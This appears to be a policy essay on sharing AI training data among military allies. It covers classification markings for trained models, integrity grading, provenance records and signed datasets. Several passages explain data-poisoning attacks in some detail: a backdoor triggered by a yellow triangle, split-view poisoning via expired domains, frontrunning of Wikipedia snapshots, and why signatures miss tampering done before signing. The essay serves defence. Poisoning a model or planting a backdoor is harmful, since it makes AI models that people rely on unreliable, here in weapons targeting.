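Computer-security theory supports the same conclusion. The Bell-LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s to protect military secrets on shared computers, has two main rules. Users may not read files above their own level, and a program that reads one file while changing another may not move information to a lower level. Course slides from Portland State University (2008) summarize the second rule as "No write down". Training software reads pictures and writes parameters, so under this rule the parameters must be classified at least as highly as the most secret picture. This applies even if no secret reached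 the parameters, because one might have.

That assumption is reasonable for AI models. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the US contractor Everforth ECS, describes how an outsider can query a model repeatedly to work out whether a particular picture was in its training data, or to reconstruct a rough version of a sensitive image. The company concludes that a model inherits the classification of its data.

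The main argument on the other side is that a model is too small to contain most of the pictures it was trained on. A model with 25 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes. If it was trained on a million pictures, that is 100 bytes per picture, about as much as a line or two of text.

But the existence of a picture can be secret. If State C's pictures are the only ones of a rare air-defence radar, a model that recognises the radar reveals that somebody in the coalition has photographed it, even if nobody can recover a single picture.

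US officials do not seem to have settled in public whether a trained model takes on the markings of its data. In March, ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the US classification system, told agencies that the existing rules apply when they use classified information with AI, and banned them from entering it into systems connected to unapproved networks. The notice does not address trained models' markings. The US Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025), does not discuss classification differences, except to refer users of the most sensitive intelligence to existing policies. It does recommend reviewing what a system produces and changing its security category if necessary.

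It is becoming more urgent to settle which allies may have a model trained on classified data. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon is discussing plans to let AI companies train models on such data. Previously, models could be used to process classified data but not trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but ownership alone does not determine which allies may have the resulting model.

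Until there is an official rule, a coalition would do well to apply the data's markings to any model trained on it by default, and let originators relax them after testing what the model reveals about their data. This fits ICD 710, which allows exceptions with the originator's consent. The default would be inconvenient for models that keep learning, such as those the AUKUS drones retrained in flight, because one restricted picture could change the list of countries allowed to have the model during a flight.

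### How lists shrink when data is combined

US agencies already have rules for a document whose paragraphs have different markings. The document takes the highest classification of any paragraph, and its release list includes only the countries on every paragraph's list:

classification = highest of all the inputs

release list = L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

L₁ to Lₙ are the inputs' lists, and ∩ means "the countries that appear in both". If one paragraph may go to Japan and New Zealand and another only to New Zealand, the whole document may go only to New Zealand. If the lists have no foreign country in common, the document becomes NOFORN.

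Suppose State B lets States A, B and C have its pictures, while State D lets States A, B and D have its own. States A and C let all four have theirs. If the same rule applies to models, the choice of training data determines who can have the result:

| Training data | Pictures | States that may have the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | A and B |
| Everything except State D's | 950,000 | A, B and C |
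| Everything except State B's | 750,000 | A, B and D |
| Only State A's and State C's | 700,000 | All four |

States C and D contributed 150,000 pictures between them, but neither is allowed to have the model trained on all the pooled data, so they would have good reason to wonder why they joined.

The coalition cannot remove State D's contribution from a single trained model the way it can cut restricted paragraphs from a document, because every picture changes many of the same parameters. A system of ten models trained on separate shards of the data comes closer to allowing this. With the shards grouped by contributor, the coalition could leave the model trained on State D's shard out of State C's copy. State D's copy would have to leave out the models trained on three shards that contain State B's pictures, including the shard that holds State D's own pictures.

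The coalition could instead train the first three models in the table. States A and B would use the first, State C the second and State D the third. That would take 2.7 times as much training as a single model, and State D would still lose the benefit of a quarter of the pool.

The extra training required by the release lists would also give States A and B one model trained with State D's pictures and one trained without them. Comparing the two might expose the yellow triangle.

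Under the ODNI manual, a document with some paragraphs marked REL TO and others marked only RELIDO becomes NOFORN, even though every originator was willing to share in some way. The same could happen to a model if contributors used different markings for equally harmless pictures. Contributors should agree on one form of marking before anyone uploads data.

Facts that are harmless separately can become classified through compilation, when together they reveal something new. For example, a thousand unclassified pictures of parked vehicles might show which units have received new equipment. So the model needs at least the highest classification among its inputs, and somebody still has to consider what the whole collection reveals.

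Contributors should also avoid restricting pictures out of habit. ODNI tells agencies to use the least restrictive appropriate controls and encourages recipients to challenge markings they think are wrong. A careless NOFORN marking on one pooled batch could keep every foreign partner from receiving the finished model.

### Markings that software can read

Nobody could apply these rules by hand to a million pictures, but two NATO standards let software do it. STANAG 4774 specifies how to write a machine-readable confidentiality marking, including the policy it follows, the classification and any further restrictions. STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind the marking to the data. A technical guide, *STANAG 4774 / 4778 Classification Labels*, explains that the binding should reveal whether anybody has changed the marking or separated it from the data. A gateway between two networks can then allow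 or block a file based on its marking.

NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) gives a common way to describe bindings of different types and strengths. Storing a marking beside a picture keeps the two together in normal use, but an intruder could change both. A cryptographic signature over the two makes such a change detectable.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have been developing a parallel standard, ACP-240. It uses the Zero Trust Data Format, which encrypts data and packages it with rules about who may open it. "Zero trust" means that being on an approved network is not enough to get access. According to Virtru, a company that helped develop the format, the protection stays with the data wherever it goes.

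The NATO and Five Eyes standards had been moving apart for several years. Kille (2026), in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards*, reports that the Five Eyes communications board decided early in 2026 to align its rules for markings and access control fully with NATO's, and did so in an amendment to ACP-240. The two groups met in May 2026 and broadly agreed on what to do next about encryption, but they still have to write joint specifications for managing keys and opening encrypted files across national systems.

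Everfox (2025), another security company, says that the Five Eyes partners and other allies have adopted ACP-240. But Virtru's *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240* mentions that users in that operation still had to run older systems, which protect the network rather than the data, for parts of their mission. Kille, Virtru and Everfox all have products to sell in this market, so their admissions of unfinished work are probably more informative than their enthusiasm.

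The encryption could help a coalition track and control the use of training data, though its designers may not have had this in mind. If training software has to request a key for each batch, the service that issues the keys can record which system opened which batch and when. Those records would supply much of the log a coalition needs for a recall. Refusing further keys for a suspect batch would also stop new training on it.

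However, the software has to decrypt a picture to learn from it, and the picture's access rules do not carry over to the model's parameters, so someone has to give the finished model its own marking.

### A valid marking on a poisoned picture

If State D's software signed each picture together with its release marking when the picture reached a national store, the signature would expose any later change to either. But if an intruder had added the yellow triangle a minute before the signing, the signature would still be valid, and so would the "REL TO" marking, which was never meant to verify what a picture shows.

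The signature also protects only the data it covers. Image collections often keep annotations in a separate file. If State D signs the pictures but not that file, an intruder can change 500 "tank" labels to "civilian truck" without invalidating any signature. A coalition should sign each picture, its annotation and its marking together. It should also sign a list of everything in each batch. Otherwise, an intruder could remove the winter pictures without invalidating the remaining signatures.

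Developers usually crop or resize pictures before training, and the new files no longer match the old signatures. The preparation software could check each original's signature, make the change and sign the result, but an intruder who controlled that software could add triangles and sign the altered pictures too. The coalition would need to keep the originals so that somebody could repeat the preparation on a sample and compare the results.

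Valid markings may make people less careful. A gateway that accepts a file because its marking is in order has checked only who may see it, but a busy official could easily take acceptance to mean that the data is also trustworthy.

### The reverse rule for integrity

Anything made from several inputs should be trusted only as much as the least trustworthy of them, even if it is marked as secret as the most secret. This limit on trust is the central idea of the 1977 Biba model, which reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules. The model sorts data by how much damage sabotage could do, rather than a leak. The two amounts can be very different. Anyone may look at a map of public roads, but an army that plans its supply routes with the map needs to know that nobody has tampered with it.

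Biba's model has several versions. In the strictest, a trusted program may not read less trusted data at all, so a coalition could not train a high-grade model on low-grade pictures. A "low-water mark" version lets the program read them but lowers its grade. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a form of this in which both the program and whatever it changes fall to the minimum:

grade of the product = lowest grade among the inputs

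Suppose training software starts at grade A. It drops to B when it reads pictures graded B, then to D when it reads a batch graded D. The model it writes is graded D, and reading more A-grade pictures afterwards does not raise the grade. The next model it trains will also be graded D unless somebody restarts the software from a clean copy.

Almost every large pool would end up with a poor grade under this rule. If a pool has 40 batches and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a D or worse, the chance that at least one gets such a grade is about 87 percent. With 100 batches, it is more than 99 percent. Soon nearly all the coalition's models would be graded D or worse, and the grade would not help anyone choose between them.

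The Admiralty code's grade F, for sources that nobody can yet judge, adds to the problem. Counting F as the lowest grade would downgrade the whole pool whenever a new contributor joined, while ignoring F would let in unaudited data without lowering the pool's grade.

Yet the lowest-grade rule is more sensible than those results suggest. Good pictures do not cancel out a backdoor, so a model may be no more trustworthy in that respect than its worst batch of training data.

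A release marking and an integrity grade therefore have to be separate. Ray (2018) points out in his course notes that using one marking for both imposes conflicting rules. Information may move only to higher levels of secrecy and only to lower levels of trust, so under a single marking it could not move between levels at all. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, keeps the two separate. It treats each result as at least as confidential as its most sensitive input and no more trusted than its least trusted input.

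The two restrictions also differ in who can lift them. State B can add State D to its release list whenever it likes, because the list records State B's decision. The grade on State D's pictures depends on whether they are genuine, which State D cannot change by decision, so the grade should rise only when somebody has new evidence, such as a clean audit.

### Recording shares and grades

Instead of reducing a pool to one letter, the coalition could record what went into it. Suppose each state has a single collection line, and audits have found these error rates:

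| State | Share of the pool | Grade | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | B | 0.8% | 4,800 |
| B | 25% | A | 0.4% | 1,000 |
| C | 10% | B | 0.9% | 900 |
| D | 5% | D | 4% | 2,000 |
| Whole pool | 100% | D under the lowest-grade rule | 0.87% | 8,700 |

The average error rate would earn a B, while the lowest-grade rule gives a D. An army choosing software to suggest pictures to an analyst may care mostly about the average, but one choosing a model for a drone that finds its own targets should look at the D, and might ask for a version trained without the D-grade batch.

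Research on AI agents has been moving towards similar records. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the integrity marking on a piece of data lists the sources that influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests also measuring how much each source contributed. At present, when a language model combines several sources, a cautious system must assume that all their markings apply to the answer. These proposals concern what an agent reads while it works rather than what a model learned in training, but the problem of mixed sources is much the same.

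Measuring each state's contribution is the hard part. A state's share of the data is a reasonable guide to the effect of its honest mistakes, but a poor guide to the effect of a backdoor. State D supplied 5 percent of the pictures, yet it may have no influence on whether the model calls a plain truck a truck, and nearly all the influence on whether the model calls a tank with a yellow triangle a truck.

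*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a way to avoid overcautious markings. Some systems identify which inputs influenced an answer, then produce it again using only those. A coalition could do the equivalent with a pool by training a model without State D's pictures and checking whether it is any worse. If it is not, the coalition can use that model, which has a better grade and may also go to State C. This requires a second training run, but one may be necessary anyway because of the release lists.

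### What a provenance marking would contain

US regulations in the eCFR already require a contractor who writes a classified document from several classified sources to list those sources. The list helps officials work out how long the new document must stay classified. A similar list for a model would help them find its data. DoD comes a little closer to this purpose by recommending documentation of the origins and reliability of data to help categorise the resulting AI system.

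The table lists fields that a provenance marking for training data might add to a release marking. The examples are invented, and no alliance appears to have adopted such a marking.

| Field | Example for one batch | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Batch number and signed file list | D-0417, 5,000 pictures | Noticing missing or swapped files |
| First collector | State D, unit code 17 | Finding copies that arrived through another state |
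| Camera and annotation team | Camera type 4, team 9 | Comparing one team's work with everyone else's |
| Changes since collection | Resized in March, software version 3.2 | Finding files that went through a compromised system |
| Help from a model | Model M-12 proposed the annotations | Tracing mistakes that spread from an earlier model |
| Approved uses | Analyst software, but not weapons | Keeping to the contributor's conditions |
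| Entry in a shared grade register | Line D-3 | Looking up the current grade and any warning |

STANAG 4778 might be able to carry such a record, because it covers binding metadata in general, not just confidentiality markings. The allies would still have to agree on the fields and what they mean. Storage should not be an obstacle, since even 500 bytes per picture would add only about 500 megabytes to the pool. Staff time is scarcer, so cameras and software should fill in as many fields as possible.

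Some fields may be more sensitive than the picture they describe. All four states might be allowed to see a picture of a tank, but State D may want only a few inspectors to know which unit took it. ODNI already requires separate markings for the parts of a classified document, including its metadata. The names behind the codes could likewise have a shorter release list than the picture.

A finished model would also need a record. It should list the batches and their shares, the lowest grade among them, any public model that training started from, and the countries allowed to have the finished model. The starting model should be included because a backdoor could come from that model instead of the pooled data.

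The grade should stay out of the signed marking. A picture does not change after State D signs it, but its grade may fall the next day if somebody discovers an intruder. If the grade were part of the marking, State D would have to sign 50,000 files again, and old copies would keep circulating with the better grade. If a register holds the grade instead, the coalition changes one entry. Training software checks that entry before every run, whereas the analysts who kept using the Iraqi defector's report had no such entry to check.

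## The 2025 joint guidance on AI data security and NATO's unfinished rules

Official guidance already recommends parts of such a record, including signed data and a log of every change. The main document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Britain and New Zealand. Canada, the remaining Five Eyes member, did not sign it.

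The document is non-binding advice, which the six agencies wrote mainly for US government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They do not discuss allies who pool military data, but most of their advice on outside suppliers would apply to such allies.

### Three risks and ten recommendations

The agencies divide the risks into three groups. Problems in the data supply chain include data that is already wrong when it arrives and data that someone alters later. Maliciously modified data includes poisoning, though the agencies also put missing records, skewed samples and accidental duplicates here. Data drift means the world changes after training, so a model does worse as new vehicles replace the ones it learned to recognise.

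They make ten recommendations:

1. Get data from reliable sources, and record where it came from and what happened to it.
2. Check that nobody has altered it in storage or in transit.
3. Sign the original data and every later change.
4. Process it on trusted computers.
5. Classify it by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details or federated learning.
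9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Recommendations 5 to 9 are mainly about keeping data secret. In the fifth, the agencies say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. This somewhat supports the idea that a model should inherit the markings of its training images, although "output" more naturally means a model's answers than its parameters.

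The agencies suggest that when poisoned examples are few, adding clean data until it outnumbers them will make the model "forget" them. This advice now looks doubtful. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that clean text did little to dilute a backdoor, so a coalition should not rely on this method to remove one.

The agencies also advise against storing suspicious data, but investigators would need a sealed copy of any poisoned pictures.

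To tell drift from sabotage, the agencies suggest looking at how quickly a model gets worse. A slow decline is more likely to be drift, and a sudden one is more likely to be an attack. This test might expose someone who damages a model's accuracy, but the first snow of winter could also cause a sudden drop. A backdoor causes no drop until its trigger appears, such as a yellow triangle on a tank.

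### Hashes, signatures and one batch of pictures

Suppose State D is about to send batch D-0417, which contains 5,000 pictures, to the pool. Its software first runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code. Changing a single pixel changes about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. State A can recalculate the codes when the batch arrives, and a mismatch means a file has changed.

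An intruder who can replace a picture may be able to replace its code as well, so State D puts all the codes in a list and signs the list. The list has one code for each picture and one for each annotation, and takes up about 320 kilobytes. Software signs it by combining it with a private key that only State D holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid signature for a different list requires the private key. A certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the public key belongs to State D.

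State D could still sign a different list next month and pretend it was the original. For this reason the agencies recommend an append-only record, a log that people can add to but not rewrite. In a common design, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hashₖ = H(entryₖ, hashₖ₋₁)

H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 13. Whoever runs the log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so each of the four states should keep its own copy of the latest hash.

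The agencies recommend that anyone who crops or resizes a picture store the result as a new entry and sign it personally. Before each training run, software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developers should stop the run and audit the whole database. Personal signatures would help investigators find a dishonest annotator, but they could also reveal annotators' names to allies. State D could hide the names by issuing keys under code numbers.

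These tools catch different things:

| What happens to batch D-0417 | Hashes and signature | Append-only record |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a picture after State D signs | The check fails | Shows which version State D signed |
| State D swaps in a newly signed batch | Both versions pass | Shows the swap |
| A thief uses State D's private key to sign a false batch | The false batch passes | Shows a batch that State D may not recognise |
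| An intruder adds yellow triangles before State D signs | The batch passes | Shows nothing unusual |
| An annotator mistakes a decoy for a howitzer | The batch passes | Shows nothing unusual |

In the last two cases, the signature is genuine, but the pictures or annotations were already wrong when State D signed them. If State D discovers that a break-in began in March, its partners can also use the log to tell which batches it had already signed in February.

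The agencies advise using quantum-resistant signatures. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could use public keys to work out the private keys behind many of today's signatures, and then sign anything in State D's name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024, so a coalition could adopt them now.

A coalition that changes to a newer signature scheme should also re-sign its old batches while it can still trust the old signatures. If it waits until somebody can forge them, it can't tell whether it is re-signing State D's pictures or a forger's.

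### Buying poison for $60

Much of the guidance concerns images and text from the public web. This matters to a military pool because developers often start with a model that someone else trained on public data. The four states would probably do the same if they divided their pool into shards, and any backdoor in the public model might survive their own training.

Many large public image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Later users then download pictures that the collection's makers never saw. Researchers call this **split-view poisoning**.

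Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either of two image collections, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 pictures in the first and 75,000 in the second. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they supplied no pictures to any of them.

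The researchers tested the poisoning on their own computers. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60 percent of the time. In another test, replacing 1,000 pictures made a filter for sexual content reject a chosen harmless picture more than 90 percent of the time. They did not change any captions in either test.

The $60 estimate reflects conditions in 2023, and the agencies repeated it two years later without updating it. Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of the ten collections and recommended hash checks, which six adopted. The researchers also searched two collections for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

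Publishing hashes does not help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of faces came with hashes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. Strict checking can also reject harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. About 175 million of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed within five months of its release. Rejecting them all would have removed more than 40 percent of the collection, although the researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled.

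Allies could create the same weakness in their own pool. If the pool were only a catalogue and each state kept its pictures on its own servers, an intruder on State D's servers could send clean pictures to the auditors and poisoned ones to the training software. The coalition could prevent this by recording every file's hash before the audit and checking it before training.

In **frontrunning poisoning**, an attacker alters a source just before it is copied for use as training data. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of itself twice a month, and AI developers train on those copies instead of the live site. The copying takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so an attacker can work out almost to the minute when an article will be copied. Volunteers may reverse the edit a few minutes later, but the copy will still contain it. According to the guidance, attackers might have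 been able to poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies recommend copying articles in random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

The military equivalent would be a batch that arrives an hour before a scheduled training run, when nobody has time to audit it. A mandatory waiting period would remove the attacker's timing advantage. Ukraine already delays the release of its frames to protect its soldiers, and could use that time for checks.

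For pictures from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. A coalition should be careful with this test, since several allies may hold the same picture because they all got it from State D, just as several intelligence services had the same story from Curveball.

### From a 2021 design to content credentials

Working designs for signed training data are older than the guidance. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating photographs, video and sound. Their version, called VAMP, works like this:

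1. The maker of a dataset writes a manifest, a file that describes the data and contains hashes of the examples and their annotations, and signs it.
2. The makers of the training software do the same, because somebody who alters the software could plant a backdoor without touching the data.
3. The developer checks all the signatures and hashes before training.
4. The finished model gets its own manifest, which points back to the data, the software and any earlier model it started from.

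An investigator could follow those pointers from a faulty drone model back to batch D-0417. VAMP also writes the manifests, or their hashes, to a shared ledger that preserves the order in which they appeared. The recorded order is useful because a dishonest signer can set a computer's clock to any date.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the signing tools, the certificate authorities and every computer's operating system are secure, an assumption that the intruder in State D's network breaks. They acknowledge that their method deals with only one class of data poisoning, in which somebody changes a dataset after its maker has signed it.

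Content Credentials, the media industry's standard for signed histories, was developed by C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for showing where photographs and video came from. The standard can now be applied to datasets too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the 2021 design and explains how to do this. A single credential can cover a whole collection by listing the address and hash of each file. If a dataset's format has no room for the credential, it goes in a separate "sidecar" file.

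C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can do damage just by moving examples between them. For example, an intruder who moved every picture of a howitzer in winter out of the test set could hide a model's poor performance in snow. Even changing the order in which a model sees its training pictures can poison it.

For a coalition, Content Credentials have the advantage that camera and software companies already work with the standard, though VAMP's ledger would still be a useful addition. The C2PA guidance does not explain how to describe several models that work together, which anyone using shards would need to do. One of its sample records specifies SHA-1, an older hash function that a coalition should not use, because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. C2PA (2026) has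 since published a newer version of the main specification, so anyone building on the guidance should check it against that version.

### Whose model, and which training data?

NATO has standards for attaching markings to files, but its officials say its rules for sharing data are out of date. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised the problem at a conference in Colorado on 4 May 2026. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, reports that he was speaking about intelligence bought from companies, such as satellite images. He said the 32 allies share it through exceptions and workarounds, and need new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release.

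Lynch said AI makes this much harder. Allies then have to ask "whose model to use on what training data with what documented assumptions", how confident the model must be, and in what context they are using it. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports that he thought progress depended mainly on governance, not necessarily on more capability.

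A provenance record would cover questions similar to his. "Documented assumptions" might include that the training pictures were all taken in summer, or that nobody had audited State D's annotations. But the rules he asked for mostly concern who may use and receive data, so NATO could adopt all of them and still have no common way to record whether the data was good.

Lynch also wants a common AI model and interface across the alliance. That would make documentation easier and let 32 countries share the cost of testing one model thoroughly, but it would also give attackers a single target. Allies that use different model designs have some accidental protection, because poison that works on one design may fail on another. If NATO adopts a common model, it would be sensible to keep a second one of a different design and compare their answers.

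In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for military transformation, made a related complaint. According to the news outlet Rapporteur, he said that outdated security policies hold back NATO's use of AI by limiting allies' ability to share classified information. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the story in *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). *СМИ* (2026), from another Russian state agency, ПРАЙМ, presents the criticism as a quotation from Rapporteur's article, so the wording may not be Vandier's own. Russian state media have an obvious interest in making NATO look inept, but the complaint fits what Lynch had said openly six months earlier.

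NATO has plans for sharing more data. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the alliance's 2022 digital strategy includes a data-sharing ecosystem and that 22 members have committed to buying common cloud services. CEPA blames slow progress on a shortage of skilled staff and inflexible procurement.

The ecosystem would be a good place to keep a provenance record, and adding the fields at the start would take much less work than reconstructing them for millions of files later. If the ecosystem records only each file's owner and release list, a user will be able to find State D's pictures and confirm the right to use them, but will not learn who annotated them or whether they passed an audit.

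### Faster sharing against stricter checks

Those who want faster sharing have a good case. Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) reports that Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, thinks member states already have enough sensors to track many drones and missiles but cannot make full use of them because the data sits in incompatible systems. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) also calls for more sharing, but in a secure and trusted form.

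Europe is also under pressure to rely less on the United States. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without American help and should speed up its "coherent and safe" deployment. If they train more of their own models, they will depend more on one another's data, including data from small states with few people to check it.

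The argument for stricter checks is that fast sharing spreads bad data as quickly as good data. If all 32 allies trained on a poisoned batch within a day, it would be much harder to recall than if it had first been held for a week for an audit.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are often talking about different data. Goffus's example is tracking drones and missiles in flight. A radar track of an incoming drone is useless for stopping it after a few minutes, so allies have to share it immediately, but the same track can wait several days before anyone uses it to train a model.

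Many of the checks are also quick. A computer can hash 5,000 pictures and verify a signature in about a minute. One person could look through a random sample of 300 in two and a half hours. Getting permission from four governments could easily take longer than both, so NATO could remove some of the delays that Lynch and Vandier complain about and use part of the time saved for audits.

Waiting for an audit is risky when the enemy changes its equipment quickly. If a new type of attack drone appears, a model that wasn't trained on pictures of it may keep missing it until the new pictures pass their audit. The coalition could train software that only suggests targets to an analyst on an unaudited batch, but keep the batch out of weapons that choose their own targets until the audit is complete. An analyst who sees a strange suggestion can ignore it and report the batch.
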